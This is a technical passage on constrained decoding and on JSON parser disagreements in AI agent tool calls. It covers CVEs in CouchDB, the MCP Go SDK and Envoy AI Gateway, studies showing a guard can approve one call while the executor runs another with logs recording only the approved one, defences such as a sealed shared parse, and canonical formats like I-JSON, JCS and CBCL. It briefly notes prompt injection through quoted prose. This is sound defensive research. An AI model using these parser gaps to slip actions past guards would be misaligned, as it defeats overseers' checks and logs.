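How often this matters is disputed. A 2024 study by Tam and colleagues reported that format restrictions reduced performance on reasoning tasks. Will Kurt replied that the decline came from poor prompts and schemas. Geng and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, following Kurt's prompts, and found no decline. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 80.1% without a grammar and between 81.6% and 83.8% with one. Their schema included a field where the model could reason before answering. They released the benchmark through the Guidance project, whose engine scored highest, but the other three engines also matched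 or beat the unconstrained model on every task.

The effect of a grammar on data extraction varies with the model. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), a general JSON grammar improved performance on 100 tasks, and a grammar for the specific schema improved it further. *STAGE* found that a grammar helped a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on the task with structure but not with values. After the model was trained on the task, adding the grammar lowered schema validity by four points and the accuracy of values by two. The paper's explanation is that the grammar could only remove tokens the trained model would have written correctly. Schemas that XGrammar could not compile may also have caused part of the loss.

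A grammar applied too early can also stop an agent from using its tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that developers may want JSON only for an agent's final answer, while the engine applies the grammar from the first token. If the model's tool calls begin with a tag, the grammar masks that tag. The tag-switching in XGrammar-2 is one way to avoid this. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes remedying lost quality by having the model write a draft first and base the constrained output on it.

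### A valid call can still be wrong

Constrained decoding guarantees that the text so far could become a valid call, but not that the model will finish it. If the reply reaches its length limit, it contains only the beginning of a valid call, and a parser that repairs truncated text may turn that into a call the model never completed. Some models also produce long runs of spaces, which JSON permits between elements, and XGrammar has an option to cap them. An application should treat any reply that stopped at the limit as containing no call.

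Requiring a call creates a different risk, because the grammar stops the model from declining and it must pick a tool even if none is suitable. The engine may also fail. In *tool_choice* on Hugging Face's forum, paolovic reported that requiring a call from GLM-5.2 on one version of vLLM produced an error or hung indefinitely, although the same request worked when the model could choose whether to make a call.

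vLLM's documentation promises "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". Willard and Louf's paper contains an early example of the difference. They asked GPT-2 for the year of Noam Chomsky's birth and permitted only years from 1900 to 1999. Without the constraint, the model had rambled about 1895. With it, the model answered 1952, which has the right form but is 24 years too late.

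A narrower schema can prevent some wrong actions. If it allows only the accounts of approved suppliers, the agent can't pay anyone else. But the agent could still pay the wrong supplier on the list, or pay the right one too much.

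## Why can two programs read one JSON tool call as two different calls?

A guard can stop a payment to the wrong supplier only if it reads the same payment that the executor will make. Several programs parse a tool call on its way from the model to the tool. The provider's server extracts the call from the model's text, and some providers then return the arguments as JSON text inside a string, which every later program has to parse again. Gateways translate calls from one provider's format to another's. The agent framework parses the arguments to find the right tool, the guard to apply its policy, and the executor to run the tool. Different teams often write these programs, in different languages and with different JSON libraries.

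### Repeated names

A JSON object is a collection of names with values, such as {"count":1}. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) is the internet standard for JSON, also known as RFC 8259. Under this standard, the names in an object "SHOULD be unique". In internet standards, a capitalised "SHOULD" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so an object can repeat a name and still be valid JSON.

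JSON parsers can handle a repeated name in different ways without clearly breaking the standard. Given {"count":1,"count":2}, a parser that keeps the first copy returns a count of 1, and one that keeps the last returns 2. Bray notes that many parsers keep only the last copy, while others report an error or return every copy, and calls the behaviour "unpredictable".

The two subtraction grammars built different trees from the same string. Here, both parsers can build the same tree, an object with two members, and differ only when they turn it into a table with one value for each name. Comparing their grammars or trees would not reveal the problem.

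Requiring unique names in JSON's grammar would also make the language harder to recognise. A machine with one stack and no guessing can recognise ordinary JSON, which is deterministic context-free, but it can't compare each new name with all the earlier ones if names can be any string. A schema with a fixed list of names removes this difficulty, because the program only has to remember which names on the list it has already seen.

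Douglas Crockford, who introduced JSON in 2001, wrote in *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013) that in a perfect world the standard's rule that names "SHOULD" be unique would change to "MUST", "but we can't". He suggested instead that parsers should reject repeated names, and that any parser that accepted them must keep only the last copy. The 2017 standard doesn't include this rule, and a parallel specification from the standards body Ecma doesn't restrict repeated names at all. *RFC Errata* (RFC Editor, 2025) shows that a reader reported a contradiction between the two documents and an editor rejected the report the next day.

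### Other choices

Programs can differ on more than repeated names. Some of the other differences come from JSON and some from JSON Schema.

| Choice | One program | Another program |
|---|---|---|
| Letter case | Treats "count" and "Count" as different names | Treats them as the same name |
| Large numbers | Keeps every digit | Rounds to the nearest number it can store |
| Type conversion | Rejects the text "12" where the tool expects a number | Converts it to the number 12 |
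| Defaults | Leaves a missing optional field out | Fills in the default from the schema |
| Undeclared fields | Drops a field that the schema doesn't mention | Passes it to the tool |
| Incomplete streams | Reports an error | Closes the object and uses what has arrived |

JSON sets no limit on the size of a number, but many programs store numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format. This format can represent every integer exactly only up to 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion. It rounds the next integer, 9,007,199,254,740,993, to 9,007,199,254,740,992. Bray therefore says programs will agree only on integers strictly between −2⁵³ and 2⁵³. One program could change an identifier with 17 or more digits to a nearby one, while another program keeps it intact.

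JSON Schema accepts undeclared fields unless the schema sets additionalProperties to false. A guard might check only the declared fields and approve the call, although the tool will use every field it receives. The two main versions in use, draft-07 and 2020-12, also give some keywords different meanings.

Providers often stream a call's arguments in pieces as the model writes them, so programs must also choose whether to parse incomplete arguments. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, a November 2026 study of how software parses tool calls, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut off a set of arguments in the middle of the number 12. The partial parser in LangChain, a popular agent framework, closed the object and returned a count of 1, a value the sender never sent. Another framework passed on the unparsed text, and strict parsers rejected it. Partial parsing is useful for showing a user what a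 model is writing, but a guard that approves a partial call may approve the wrong number.

Escape sequences are less of a problem between parsers, because every parser in the study decoded them identically. However, a filter that searches the raw JSON can still miss text written with them.

### More than 30 parsers, no two alike

In a 2016 survey on seriot.ch, the programmer Nicolas Seriot measured how much JSON parsers differ. Crockford had printed the whole JSON grammar on the back of a business card, and Seriot suspected that such a short definition left a lot unspecified. Seriot wrote more than 300 test files and ran over 30 parsers on them. No two parsers accepted the same set of files.

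When an object contained the same name twice with different values, most of the parsers kept the last value. Apple's kept the first, and a few libraries for C, R and Lua kept both. Most parsers also treated the two Unicode encodings of "é" as different names, but two Swift libraries treated them as the same name.

The JSON standard does little to settle which parser is right. It requires a parser to accept all valid JSON, but also lets it limit the size of a text, the depth of its nesting, and the length and content of its strings. Seriot pointed out that a parser could refuse every string longer than three characters and still technically comply.

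Even the checking program on JSON's own website rejected the valid number `0e1` and accepted the invalid number `1.` (with nothing after the decimal point). Several other parsers also accepted `1.`, perhaps because their developers had used the checker as a reference. Developers have since corrected the checker and some of the parsers, so the survey is better evidence about the specification than about today's software.

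A disagreement of this kind, reported in 2017, let ordinary users of the database CouchDB make themselves administrators. CouchDB stored each user's roles in a JSON document and read it with two parsers, one written in JavaScript and one in Erlang. According to Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), if a document listed the roles twice, the database used the second list to decide whether the user could save the document and the first to decide what the user could do afterwards. A user could therefore put the administrator role in the first list and leave it out of the second. The flaw affected every version of the database.

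CouchDB's developers fixed the flaw by making the Erlang parser keep the last copy of a repeated name, as the JavaScript parser did. The two parsers then agreed, but the database still accepted documents with repeated names, and a proxy or backup tool that kept the first copy could still read them differently. Rejecting those documents would have protected such programs as well.

### The MCP Go SDK

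In 2026 a code library for agents, the official Go-language software development kit (SDK) for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), went through a similar repair twice. MCP messages follow the JSON-RPC 2.0 convention, which requires programs to match field names exactly. But the SDK relied on Go's standard JSON library, which ignores capitalisation when it fills in a program's data fields.

Case-insensitive parsing caused the flaw in the MCP Go SDK that NIST lists as CVE-2026-27896. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026), the Python and TypeScript SDKs would have rejected the oddly capitalised messages that the Go SDK accepted. Version 1.3.1 of the Go SDK fixed the flaw by switching to segmentio/encoding, a case-sensitive JSON library.

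The replacement parser had a different flaw. It ignored a null character at the end of a name, so it treated two names that differed only by that character as the same, and the later value replaced the earlier one. Other parsers kept the names separate. The GitHub Advisory Database published *Improper handling of null Unicode character* (2026) on 19 March, three weeks after the first advisory, and rated the new flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for the old one. The library's developers fixed the matching, and version 1.4.1 of the SDK adopted the fix. Francesco Lacerenza of the security firm Doyensec reported both flaws.

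Two months later the problem appeared in Envoy AI Gateway, a program that relays and inspects calls. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) describes a parser differential in the gateway, which had also departed from JSON-RPC's rule that names must match exactly. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz have since reported three more deployed products in which the part that checks a call and the part that executes it treat letter case differently.

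Go's developers had known about the cause for years. In *A new experimental Go API for JSON*, Tsai, Martí and colleagues (2025) called case-insensitive matching "a surprising default" and a potential security vulnerability, and cited the CouchDB flaw as a reason to reject repeated names. They could not simply change the library, because it is the fifth most imported package in Go and the Go project promises that existing programs will keep working. Thomson and Schinazi warned that software's tolerance can become an unwritten standard, and in this case Go's compatibility promise had committed the project in writing to keeping the tolerant behaviour.

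The Go developers instead wrote a second version, which rejects repeated names and matches letter case exactly. It became a standard part of Go in version 1.27. Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide* says the original "will never go away", so two Go programs can still read the same object differently.

*Package json*, the documentation for the new version of Go's JSON package, illustrates the danger with two services, one that authenticates a request and one that carries it out. If they read different usernames from the same request, a person with a valid account could act as somebody else. The new version removes several causes of such disagreements, but by default it still ignores undeclared fields, and it can lose digits from large integers when a program doesn't specify the number's type.

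The migration guide also recommends a tool called jsonsplit, which processes live data with both versions, reports any differences and returns the old version's result. This is close to the differential testing that Sassaman and colleagues used on certificates. Running both versions roughly doubles the work, so developers can apply jsonsplit to a random sample of the data.

### How often do parsers of tool calls disagree?

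Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz applied differential testing to the software that handles tool calls. They tested twelve parser configurations from Python, Go, agent frameworks and two official MCP SDKs, along with five validators, which check arguments against a schema. Each parser received the same bytes and either returned a call or rejected the input. A separate program compared the results without parsing anything itself. The researchers counted a "disagreement" when two parsers accepted the same input but returned different calls, and a "split" when only one accepted it.

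The inputs were arguments for a small imaginary tool. In 22 of them, a field name appeared twice or in a disguised form, such as with different capitals. In 43 of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven parsers in actual use, the two parsers read different values for the affected field in at least one input. (The pairs exclude the twelfth parser, which the researchers configured specially to isolate one behaviour.) No pair differed on the harmless control inputs.

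The pattern depended on which copy of a repeated name a parser used and which spellings it treated as the same name. The programming language mattered less. Two Go libraries gave different results, while the two MCP SDKs gave the same results on all 22 inputs.

The 43 pairs somewhat overstate the variety, because the eleven parsers include three configurations of Python's JSON module and two versions of segmentio/encoding, one of which contains the flaw that its developers have since fixed. Python's module keeps the last copy of a repeated name by default, but the researchers configured one version to keep the first. Still, the Python settings are documented options that a developer might choose, and the JSON standard does not warn against them.

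The two MCP SDKs did much worse on types, where they disagreed on 21 of the 22 inputs that at least one of them accepted. One SDK converted the string "12" to a number and accepted very large integers, while the other rejected both. Since 20 of the test inputs were large integers, the 21 disagreements reflect only two differences in design. Both matter in practice because a guard that enforces a maximum amount must determine whether a value is a number.

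A guard can therefore approve one call while the executor runs another. This happened in tests with real executors on benchmark tasks, and each time the guard's log recorded only the call it had approved.

An attacker would need a way to get the ambiguous text into the call. In tests of ten models, none was seen to write a repeated or disguised name into the call, even after reading a document that encouraged it. For seven of the ten, however, the researchers saw only arguments that a provider or router had already parsed, which would have hidden a repeated name. The main risk for these forms is a compromised gateway or proxy that rewrites calls in transit. It could also substitute an openly harmful call, but a working guard might reject that.

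Some tools take JSON text inside a string argument and parse it later. When the researchers asked models to copy irregular JSON into such a string, most copied it faithfully, including the repeated names. Text from a web page or document can therefore reach a second parser. Few tools seem to allow this, since only 24 of the 5,778 public tools in the researchers' survey were described as taking JSON text this way.

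### Disagreements without an attacker

Programs can also read ordinary calls differently. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz asked six commercial models to call a tool with an optional field that had a default value. Five omitted the field in all 40 of their calls. A program that fills in defaults reads such a call as containing the default value, while other programs read it as missing the field.

Suppose a payment tool has an optional currency field that defaults to US dollars. When a call for 500 omits the currency, the guard fills in dollars and approves the payment. If the executor ignores the schema's default and uses the supplier's own currency, it might pay 500 pounds. This can happen without an attack, even when both programs read the text of the call correctly.

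The researchers also collected the schemas of 106 public MCP servers, including the 100 most used in the Smithery registry. Of 4,693 distinct schemas, 558 (about 12%) could lead to different arguments or different verdicts depending on the software. Some validators accepted 17 of these schemas as valid while others rejected them. The other 541 had defaults that some programs would fill in and others wouldn't.

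The 12% is the share of schemas that permit a disagreement, so it doesn't measure how many agents experience one. A conflict arises only if the programs in a particular agent treat defaults differently, and it does harm only if the default affects what the tool does. Every schema in the survey accepted undeclared fields at the top level, and 99.8% of the tools didn't name the version of JSON Schema they used.

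### Five defences

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared five defences, assuming that the attacker knew which one was in use. They tested four of the defences in four scenarios: two with repeated names, each using a different executor, one with a disguised name, and one with a filter that searched raw text.

| Defence | How it works | Scenarios stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Strict validation | The guard checks the arguments against the schema | 0 of 4 |
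| Provider's strict mode | The provider constrains what the model can write | Not included |
| Parsing twice | The guard rejects a call if two parsers disagree about it | 2 or 3 of 4, depending on the parsers |
| Checking once | The guard parses and checks the call, then forwards the original bytes | 0 of 4 |
| Shared parse | The guard and the executor use the same parsed call | 4 of 4 |

Strict validation fails because a validator normally checks an object that a parser has already built. The parser has kept one copy of the repeated name, and that copy may be valid. The executor parses the original bytes again and may keep the other copy.

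A provider's strict mode works earlier, by excluding tokens that don't fit the schema. In the study, it made OpenAI's models include every field, which removed the disagreements over defaults. But it doesn't affect what a gateway does to the call afterwards, and it enforces whatever schema it receives, even one written by a hostile tool server.

Parsing twice catches only disagreements between the two chosen parsers. If both keep the last copy of a duplicated key and the executor keeps the first, the guard approves a different call from the one that runs. Adding a parser that resembled the executor's improved the result from two scenarios to three. To be reliable, the comparison would have to include the executor's own parser, in the same version and configuration. Sassaman and colleagues' objection to filters applies here too.

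Many gateways check a call once and then forward the bytes they received. This doesn't solve the problem of repeated names, because the executor still runs the call as its own parser reads it. Signing the original bytes wouldn't help either. A signature would prove that nobody had altered the message, but the misleading certificates in 2009 were unaltered too.

The shared parse removes the second interpretation. It works as follows:

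1. One program parses the original text, including any argument that the operator has marked as JSON text.
2. It keeps only the fields in the schema that the operator approved, at every level of nesting, and fills in that schema's defaults.
3. The guard checks the resulting object.
4. The executor runs that same object.

When a name is repeated, choosing either copy is safe for this purpose if the guard checks the copy that the executor will use, so there is no need to determine which copy is correct.

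The researchers then generated 7,412 test inputs by combining changes to names, values and numbers. Only the shared parse stopped all of them across six combinations of guard and executor, though most of the inputs were harmless to begin with. In one combination with no defence, 361 inputs caused the executor to run an action the guard had not approved. Strict validation reduced this to 352, and checking once left it at 361. The shared parse also let through all 1,120 ordinary calls the researchers had collected from commercial models.

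Removing parts of the method let some inputs through. When the program kept undeclared fields, 48 of the 7,412 inputs got through to an executor that used the old version of segmentio/encoding. That library still mistook a disguised undeclared name for a declared one, so parsing once did not help if the program passed on everything it had parsed. When the program left JSON text inside strings unparsed, up to 148 inputs got through.

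### Closed schemas and strict parsers

A developer who can't install a shared parse can remove some of the disagreements by setting `additionalProperties` to `false`. This closes the schema, so a guard rejects any call with an undeclared field. Closing the schema matters when a tool server has added a field to the schema the operator approved, because the model will usually fill in that field and a guard with an open schema will ignore it. In the study, the guard with closed schemas rejected all 207 calls that contained such a field.

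The shared parse handled the same situation by deleting the extra field, which conflicts with LangSec's rule against dropping the bad part of a message and keeping the rest. The deletion was noticed because the server required the field and rejected the calls without it. If the field had been optional, the call would have run without it. That protects the user's data, but a closed schema would also alert the operator to the problem.

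Closed schemas need maintenance. If a legitimate server adds a field in an update, the guard will reject calls that use it until somebody approves the new schema. This is reasonable for a payment tool but perhaps annoying for a weather service.

A stricter parser also helps. Go's new JSON library, when set to refuse undeclared fields, rejected all 22 inputs with repeated or disguised names. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend that SDKs reject these names, along with numbers that change when a program reads them and writes them out again. They also want MCP to require that every set of arguments have only one valid reading. These measures would not cover some cases, such as filters that search raw text, but they require much less coordination than a shared parse.

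### What a shared parse requires

The guard and the executor can easily share a parsed object when they belong to the same program. If they run on different machines, the call crosses the network as bytes, and the executor has to parse it again. The guard must therefore write out the object it approved in a canonical form that every parser reads the same way, and discard the bytes it received.

The guard also needs to protect that new text on its way to the executor. In the researchers' design, the guard attaches a seal, which is a code computed from the call and its identifier. Computing the code requires a secret key that the guard and the executor share. The executor checks the seal before parsing anything. Without the seal, attacks that inserted repeated names between the guard and the executor succeeded against five of six executors.

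The seal includes each call's identifier because one model reply can contain several calls. If the guard matches its approvals to calls by order and the executor matches them by identifier, the executor may run a call that the guard rejected, even though both parsed every argument identically. The researchers produced this error in 10 of 18 runs, using a guard and lookup rules they had written themselves. The sealed shared parse prevented it in all 18.

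The seal doesn't protect against someone who has the key. An attacker could also resend an approved message, unless the executor records the messages it has run. For streamed calls, the guard has to wait for the complete arguments before checking them.

The prototype doesn't check types, and it can't follow schemas that offer alternative structures. About 2% of the tools in the survey used such alternatives or related features, but nearly a quarter of the servers had at least one of those tools. The method also depends on operators to mark the arguments that contain JSON text. None of the public schemas marked them, and the 24 tools that took such text mentioned it only in their descriptions.

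The same researchers designed the attacks, the guards' policies and the defence, so the perfect score shows that the defence works against the parser differences they knew about. The mechanism is more persuasive than the score, because an executor that never parses the original bytes can't read them differently from the guard. A bug in the shared parser would make both programs misread the call in the same way, but the guard would still check the call that runs.

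### Logs and approval screens

An investigator who suspects a wrong call will usually start with the guard's log. In every attack that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz built, that log recorded only the approved call, even though a different one had run. They recommend recording what the executor received alongside what the guard approved. A program can then compare the two and report any difference. This check detects the problem only after the call has run, but developers can add it without redesigning the agent.

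An approval screen can mislead a person in the same way. A screen that lists only the fields in the approved schema would omit any undeclared field. Raw JSON would include it, but few people would notice a repeated name in a long list of arguments. The screen should therefore display the parsed object that the executor will run.

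## Can messages between agents be held to a simple canonical grammar?

A guard that approves a call may have to send it to an executor on another machine, which will parse it again and may interpret it differently. Agents that exchange messages have the same problem, and they usually share less software. Designers have tried three levels of strictness. A restricted profile of JSON forbids the features that programs interpret differently. A canonical form permits only one way to write each value. The strictest option is a new language with a grammar simple enough for a proof checker to verify its parser.

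### JSON without the disputed parts

In 2015 the IETF published a restricted profile called I-JSON, short for "Internet JSON". Bray (2015), in *The I-JSON Message Format*, sets three main limits:

- Messages must use UTF-8, without unpaired surrogates or the code points that Unicode defines as noncharacters.
- No object may repeat a name, even if an escape sequence disguises the repetition.
- Numbers should not need more range or precision than a 64-bit floating-point number offers. Larger ones belong in strings.

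Every I-JSON message is also ordinary JSON, so a sender can adopt the profile without changing the receiver. But the protection depends on the receiver. Bray permits receivers to reject messages that break the rules, and protocol designers can require them to.

A database that enforced I-JSON would have rejected the user documents behind the CouchDB flaw, because they contained the "roles" key twice. I-JSON would not have prevented the first flaw in the MCP Go SDK, because it treats "count" and "Count" as different names. One object may contain both, and a parser that ignores capitalisation will still confuse them. I-JSON also treats the two Unicode encodings of "é" as different.

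I-JSON forbids repeated names within an object, so it is not a deterministic context-free language unless a schema limits the names that objects may use. LangSec's advice to keep languages simple therefore conflicts here with its advice to make all endpoints parse alike, and making them parse alike seems the better choice.

### One way to write each value

Digital signatures need more than a restricted profile such as I-JSON, because changing a single byte of the signed data invalidates them. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form for I-JSON. For example, it converts `{"b":2.0,"a":1}` to `{"a":1,"b":2}`.

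1. It parses the text and checks that it is valid I-JSON.
2. It writes each number as JavaScript would, so 2.0 becomes 2.
3. It sorts the names by the numeric codes of their characters, which puts "a" before "b". It does the same in nested objects but leaves the order of lists alone.
4. It removes any spaces between elements and encodes the result as UTF-8.

The result is `{"a":1,"b":2}`. A program that started with the fields in the other order, or with 1.0 instead of 1, would produce the same 13 bytes.

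JCS treats every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which can change more than its appearance.

| Number in the message | Canonical form |
|---|---|
| 4.50 | 4.5 |
| 1E30 | 1e+30 |
| 333333333.33333329 | 333333333.3333333 |
| 295147905179352825856 | 295147905179352830000 |

The last number is 2⁶⁸, which 64-bit floating point can represent exactly. JavaScript writes only enough digits to identify the stored value and fills the rest with zeros. A program that also uses floating point will read the canonical form back as 2⁶⁸, but one that keeps every digit will read a different integer. Rounding can also give two long account numbers the same canonical form, and therefore the same signature. Rundgren and colleagues require applications to put such numbers in strings, and expect most applications to avoid floating point for money.

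If a parser converts the string "055" to a number and later writes it back as "55", the signature no longer matches, which at least makes the error visible.

JCS does not settle several questions from the previous section. It copies strings exactly, so two supplier names that look identical can have different canonical forms. It has no rule for whether a missing field takes a default value, whether a tool may receive undeclared fields, or whether the string "12" is acceptable where a tool expects a number.

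It also lets the sender transmit ordinary JSON and use the canonical form only to compute the signature. The receiver parses the message, converts the result to canonical form and checks the signature against that. If the parser silently drops one copy of a repeated name, the signature may still match, although another program could read the same bytes differently. Rundgren and colleagues require the receiver to check for valid I-JSON first, but their suggested procedure uses existing JSON tools, many of which don't report repeated names. A stricter design would send the canonical form itself, so that the receiver could convert each message again and reject any that changed.

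### CBCL

*CBCL*, Hugo O'Connor's paper for the 2026 LangSec workshop, describes a language designed from the start to be fully checkable. Its name, Common Business Communication Language, comes from a 1982 proposal by computer scientist John McCarthy.

CBCL messages are S-expressions, the nested lists in parentheses that the programming language Lisp uses. One of O'Connor's examples, `(ask @alice "Status of task-42?" :thread conv-17)`, contains the message type, the recipient, the content and an optional named field. CBCL has eight core message types, including tell, ask, reply and error. Wrappers can add a signature or a time limit to a message.

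Eight message types are too few for most businesses, so agents can define more while running. A dialect is a named collection of new message types, each with a template that translates it into core messages. A logistics dialect might define a "track-shipment" message, which expands into a "tell" message to a tracking service. If the sender leaves out the priority, the template fills in "normal". In CBCL the default is part of the translation, so every agent with the same dialect applies it, whereas some programs ignore the defaults in a JSON Schema.

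A dialect definition is itself a CBCL message, so agents can teach each other dialects without needing a second parser. Before installing one, an agent checks three rules:

- **No recursion.** A template may not use its own message type, either directly or through other templates. Otherwise a type that expanded into two copies of itself would keep growing.
- **Declared resource limits.** Each dialect must state its limits, which can be at most 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and one second of checking.
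- **No redefinition of the core.** A dialect cannot change what "tell" or any other core type means, so agents always have some messages in common.

The templates can insert values and choose between a fixed number of cases, and the software expands each message only once. They are therefore much weaker than a programming language.

### Why a dialect needs a tag

Even harmless dialects could make the language harder to recognise, because the union of two deterministic context-free languages isn't always deterministic. For example, a machine with one stack can recognise strings in which a run of a's is followed by equally many b's, without guessing. It can do the same for strings with twice as many b's as a's. But it can't recognise both sets together without guessing, because it would have to settle on a way to count the b's before reading them all.

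CBCL requires every dialect message to appear inside a wrapper that begins with the word `lang` and the dialect's name. The parser reads this label and switches to that dialect's rules, so it doesn't have to guess which rules apply. The labels, not the limits on recursion or resources, keep the language in the deterministic context-free class.

This argument assumes that no agent has two dialects with the same name. CBCL identifies each dialect by a hash, a short code computed from its definition, and an agent refuses a second dialect that has the same name but a different hash. This check only compares dialects within one agent, so two agents that had learned different dialects under the same name could both accept a message and expand it into different requests, unless they compared hashes first. O'Connor also recommends that an agent run a dialect's worked examples through its own software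 before claiming to support it, which would catch some of these differences.

### What the proofs cover

O'Connor formalised CBCL in the proof checker Lean, in about 5,400 lines containing 176 theorems. The theorems show that the parser always finishes and accepts exactly the messages in the formal grammar. They also show that the recursion check misses no violations, and that installing an approved dialect keeps the language deterministic context-free. Lean can produce a working parser from these proofs.

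Developers would probably use a different parser, which O'Connor wrote in Rust for speed and easier integration, and the proofs don't cover it. O'Connor tests it against the parser from Lean, but as with the certificate parsers, testing can't rule out every disagreement. The theorems are also about the grammar as O'Connor wrote it in Lean, so they don't establish that it matches the published draft specification. The paper acknowledges that implementations might still differ on Unicode.

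CBCL's canonical form for signatures is an odd exception to its design, because it writes the length of each string before the string, and length fields of unlimited size are not context-free. This probably does little harm, because agents use the form for signing and hashing and exchange messages in the ordinary notation.

Staying within the deterministic context-free class also limits what a dialect can do. Its templates cannot add up the lines of an invoice, verify a checksum or confirm that a reply belongs to an earlier question. A business would have to write ordinary code for these checks, which the proofs would not cover. The Rust software parses and checks a simple message in under 400 nanoseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

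### Do MCP and LLM agents accept an unbounded language?

A table in *CBCL* places MCP and LLM agents in the unrestricted class, which requires a Turing machine, and CBCL in the deterministic context-free class. But an MCP message is a JSON object, and a machine with one stack can recognise ordinary JSON, so the comparison does not show that MCP messages are impossible to check reliably.

O'Connor's footnote to the table explains the difference. The classes describe everything that happens to a message, including what tools do with it, and an MCP tool may run arbitrary code. But another footnote excludes tools and agents' actions from CBCL's entry, even though a CBCL message could also carry a request for a tool to run a program. If the table applied the same scope to both protocols, the difference would be much smaller. CBCL would still have the advantages of a stricter grammar, verified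 limits on its extensions and a proof about its parser.

The paper draws a similarly unsupported conclusion about prompt injection. It argues that CBCL addresses the underlying weakness because its parser never confuses instructions with data. This is true of the parser, but several of the paper's example messages contain a quoted English sentence. The parser treats that sentence as a string, while a language model would process it as prose and might follow it as an instruction. None of the paper's tests involved a language model.

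A malformed message can't put a verified parser into an unplanned state or keep it running forever, and a guard and an executor that both use the parser will derive the same structure from the same bytes. But the parser can't establish that the content is true or that the requested action is safe. For example, a supplier's agent could send a valid CBCL message asking for $1,000,000 when the manager had approved $1,000.

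### What MCP requires

The current MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists messaging between agents among the priorities for later releases, so some of the specification's rules may change.

The Model Context Protocol's rules on schema versions are fairly strict. Under its *Overview* (2026), a schema that doesn't name its version uses JSON Schema 2020-12, a default that took effect in a 2025 revision. Every program must support 2020-12 and return an error for any version it doesn't support. Almost none of the public tools that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz surveyed named a version, so nearly all of their schemas count as 2020-12, including any that a developer wrote for draft-07.

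The July revision also made schemas more expressive, contrary to LangSec's advice. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a tool's schema may now use any keyword in JSON Schema 2020-12. This includes alternatives between structures, which the prototype of the shared parse can't handle. The specification includes rules meant to limit the resulting problems. Programs should cap the depth of a schema or the time they spend on it, and they must not automatically fetch parts of it from the network. They should reject a schema that fails validation because an external part is missing.

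The overview sets no rule on repeated names, which leaves only JSON's own recommendation to avoid them.

The message definitions allow extra fields in both parameters and results. The code in Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28* shows that the official Python SDK drops at least some fields it doesn't recognise. For a tool that takes no parameters, however, the Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended a closed schema, which rejects any argument.

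The rules are stricter for "resultType", the field in each result that determines how the client should parse the rest. A client must treat an unknown value as invalid, but if the field is missing, it must assume the value "complete", because older servers don't send it. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus made much the same distinction in 2012 between unknown error codes and damaged length fields.

The revision also introduced a new way for programs to interpret the same request differently. Requests over HTTP must now repeat some information from the JSON, such as the method, in a header. A gateway can read the header without parsing the JSON, while the server may act on the JSON. MCP defines an error for mismatches, but a gateway that reads only the header depends on the server to detect them.

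Even MCP's official definitions have been inconsistent with each other. Its maintainers write the message definitions in TypeScript and generate a JSON Schema file from them. Before the July revision, a generator setting restricted certain limits and defaults to integers in the JSON Schema, while the TypeScript allowed any number. Two developers could each have followed an official definition and built programs that accepted different messages.

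### What A2A requires

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different companies find each other and delegate tasks. Google released it in April 2025, and its designers froze version 1.0 in March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*. The protocol's authoritative definition is a file in Protocol Buffers, a notation for structured data, and the project generates a JSON Schema from it. Tyk's *A2A protocol* reports that this schema also uses version 2020-12 of JSON Schema.

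Each A2A agent publishes a "card", a JSON file that describes what it can do. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, an agent that signs its card signs the JCS form. JCS accepts only I-JSON, so a signed card may not repeat a name within an object. The same guide calls A2A's JSON notation "canonical", but this seems to mean only "official", because signing a card would not require a separate conversion if the notation fixed every byte.

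A2A also has a way to mark new features that a program must not ignore. I-JSON's specification advises protocol designers to have programs ignore unknown fields, and calls the opposite policy "overly restrictive and brittle" in general. In A2A, an agent can declare an extension as required, and the client must then understand and comply with it, according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. The extension's designer, rather than each receiver, can therefore decide whether it is safe to ignore.

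The I-JSON advice suits descriptive information better than a tool's arguments. A guard can safely ignore an unknown argument only if it removes that argument before passing the call on.

### What strictness costs

A2A's move to version 1.0 shows how disruptive changing a message format can be. Earlier versions labelled each object with its kind, but programs now have to infer the kind from which field is present. The names of task states also changed, for example from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". The Agentic AI Foundation warns in its guide that these changes affect every parser developers had written. According to *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a server that upgrades without changing its configuration locks out older clients. To continue supporting them, the operator has to enable both versions and advertise each one separately on the agent's card.

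The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now lets a tool return a list or a single number as its structured result, but older clients may accept only an object. Servers that return these new forms and want to support older clients must therefore include the same result as text. Every client then receives two copies of the result, and a faulty or hostile server could make them differ.

Adoption is another obstacle. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, examined 22 AI companies and found that only 5 use A2A, even though it came from Google. CBCL has a draft specification and five example dialects with 37 message types in total, but the CBCL paper reports no use in a working business.

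Publishing a specification doesn't make its users follow it, either. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* counts 421 providers that publish an A2A card, and 258 of them conform to version 1.0. A client that rejected the nonconforming cards would lose access to 39% of the providers. Thomson and Schinazi would expect tolerating those cards to make the problem permanent, but a company that wants its agent to find suppliers has little reason to be the first to refuse them.

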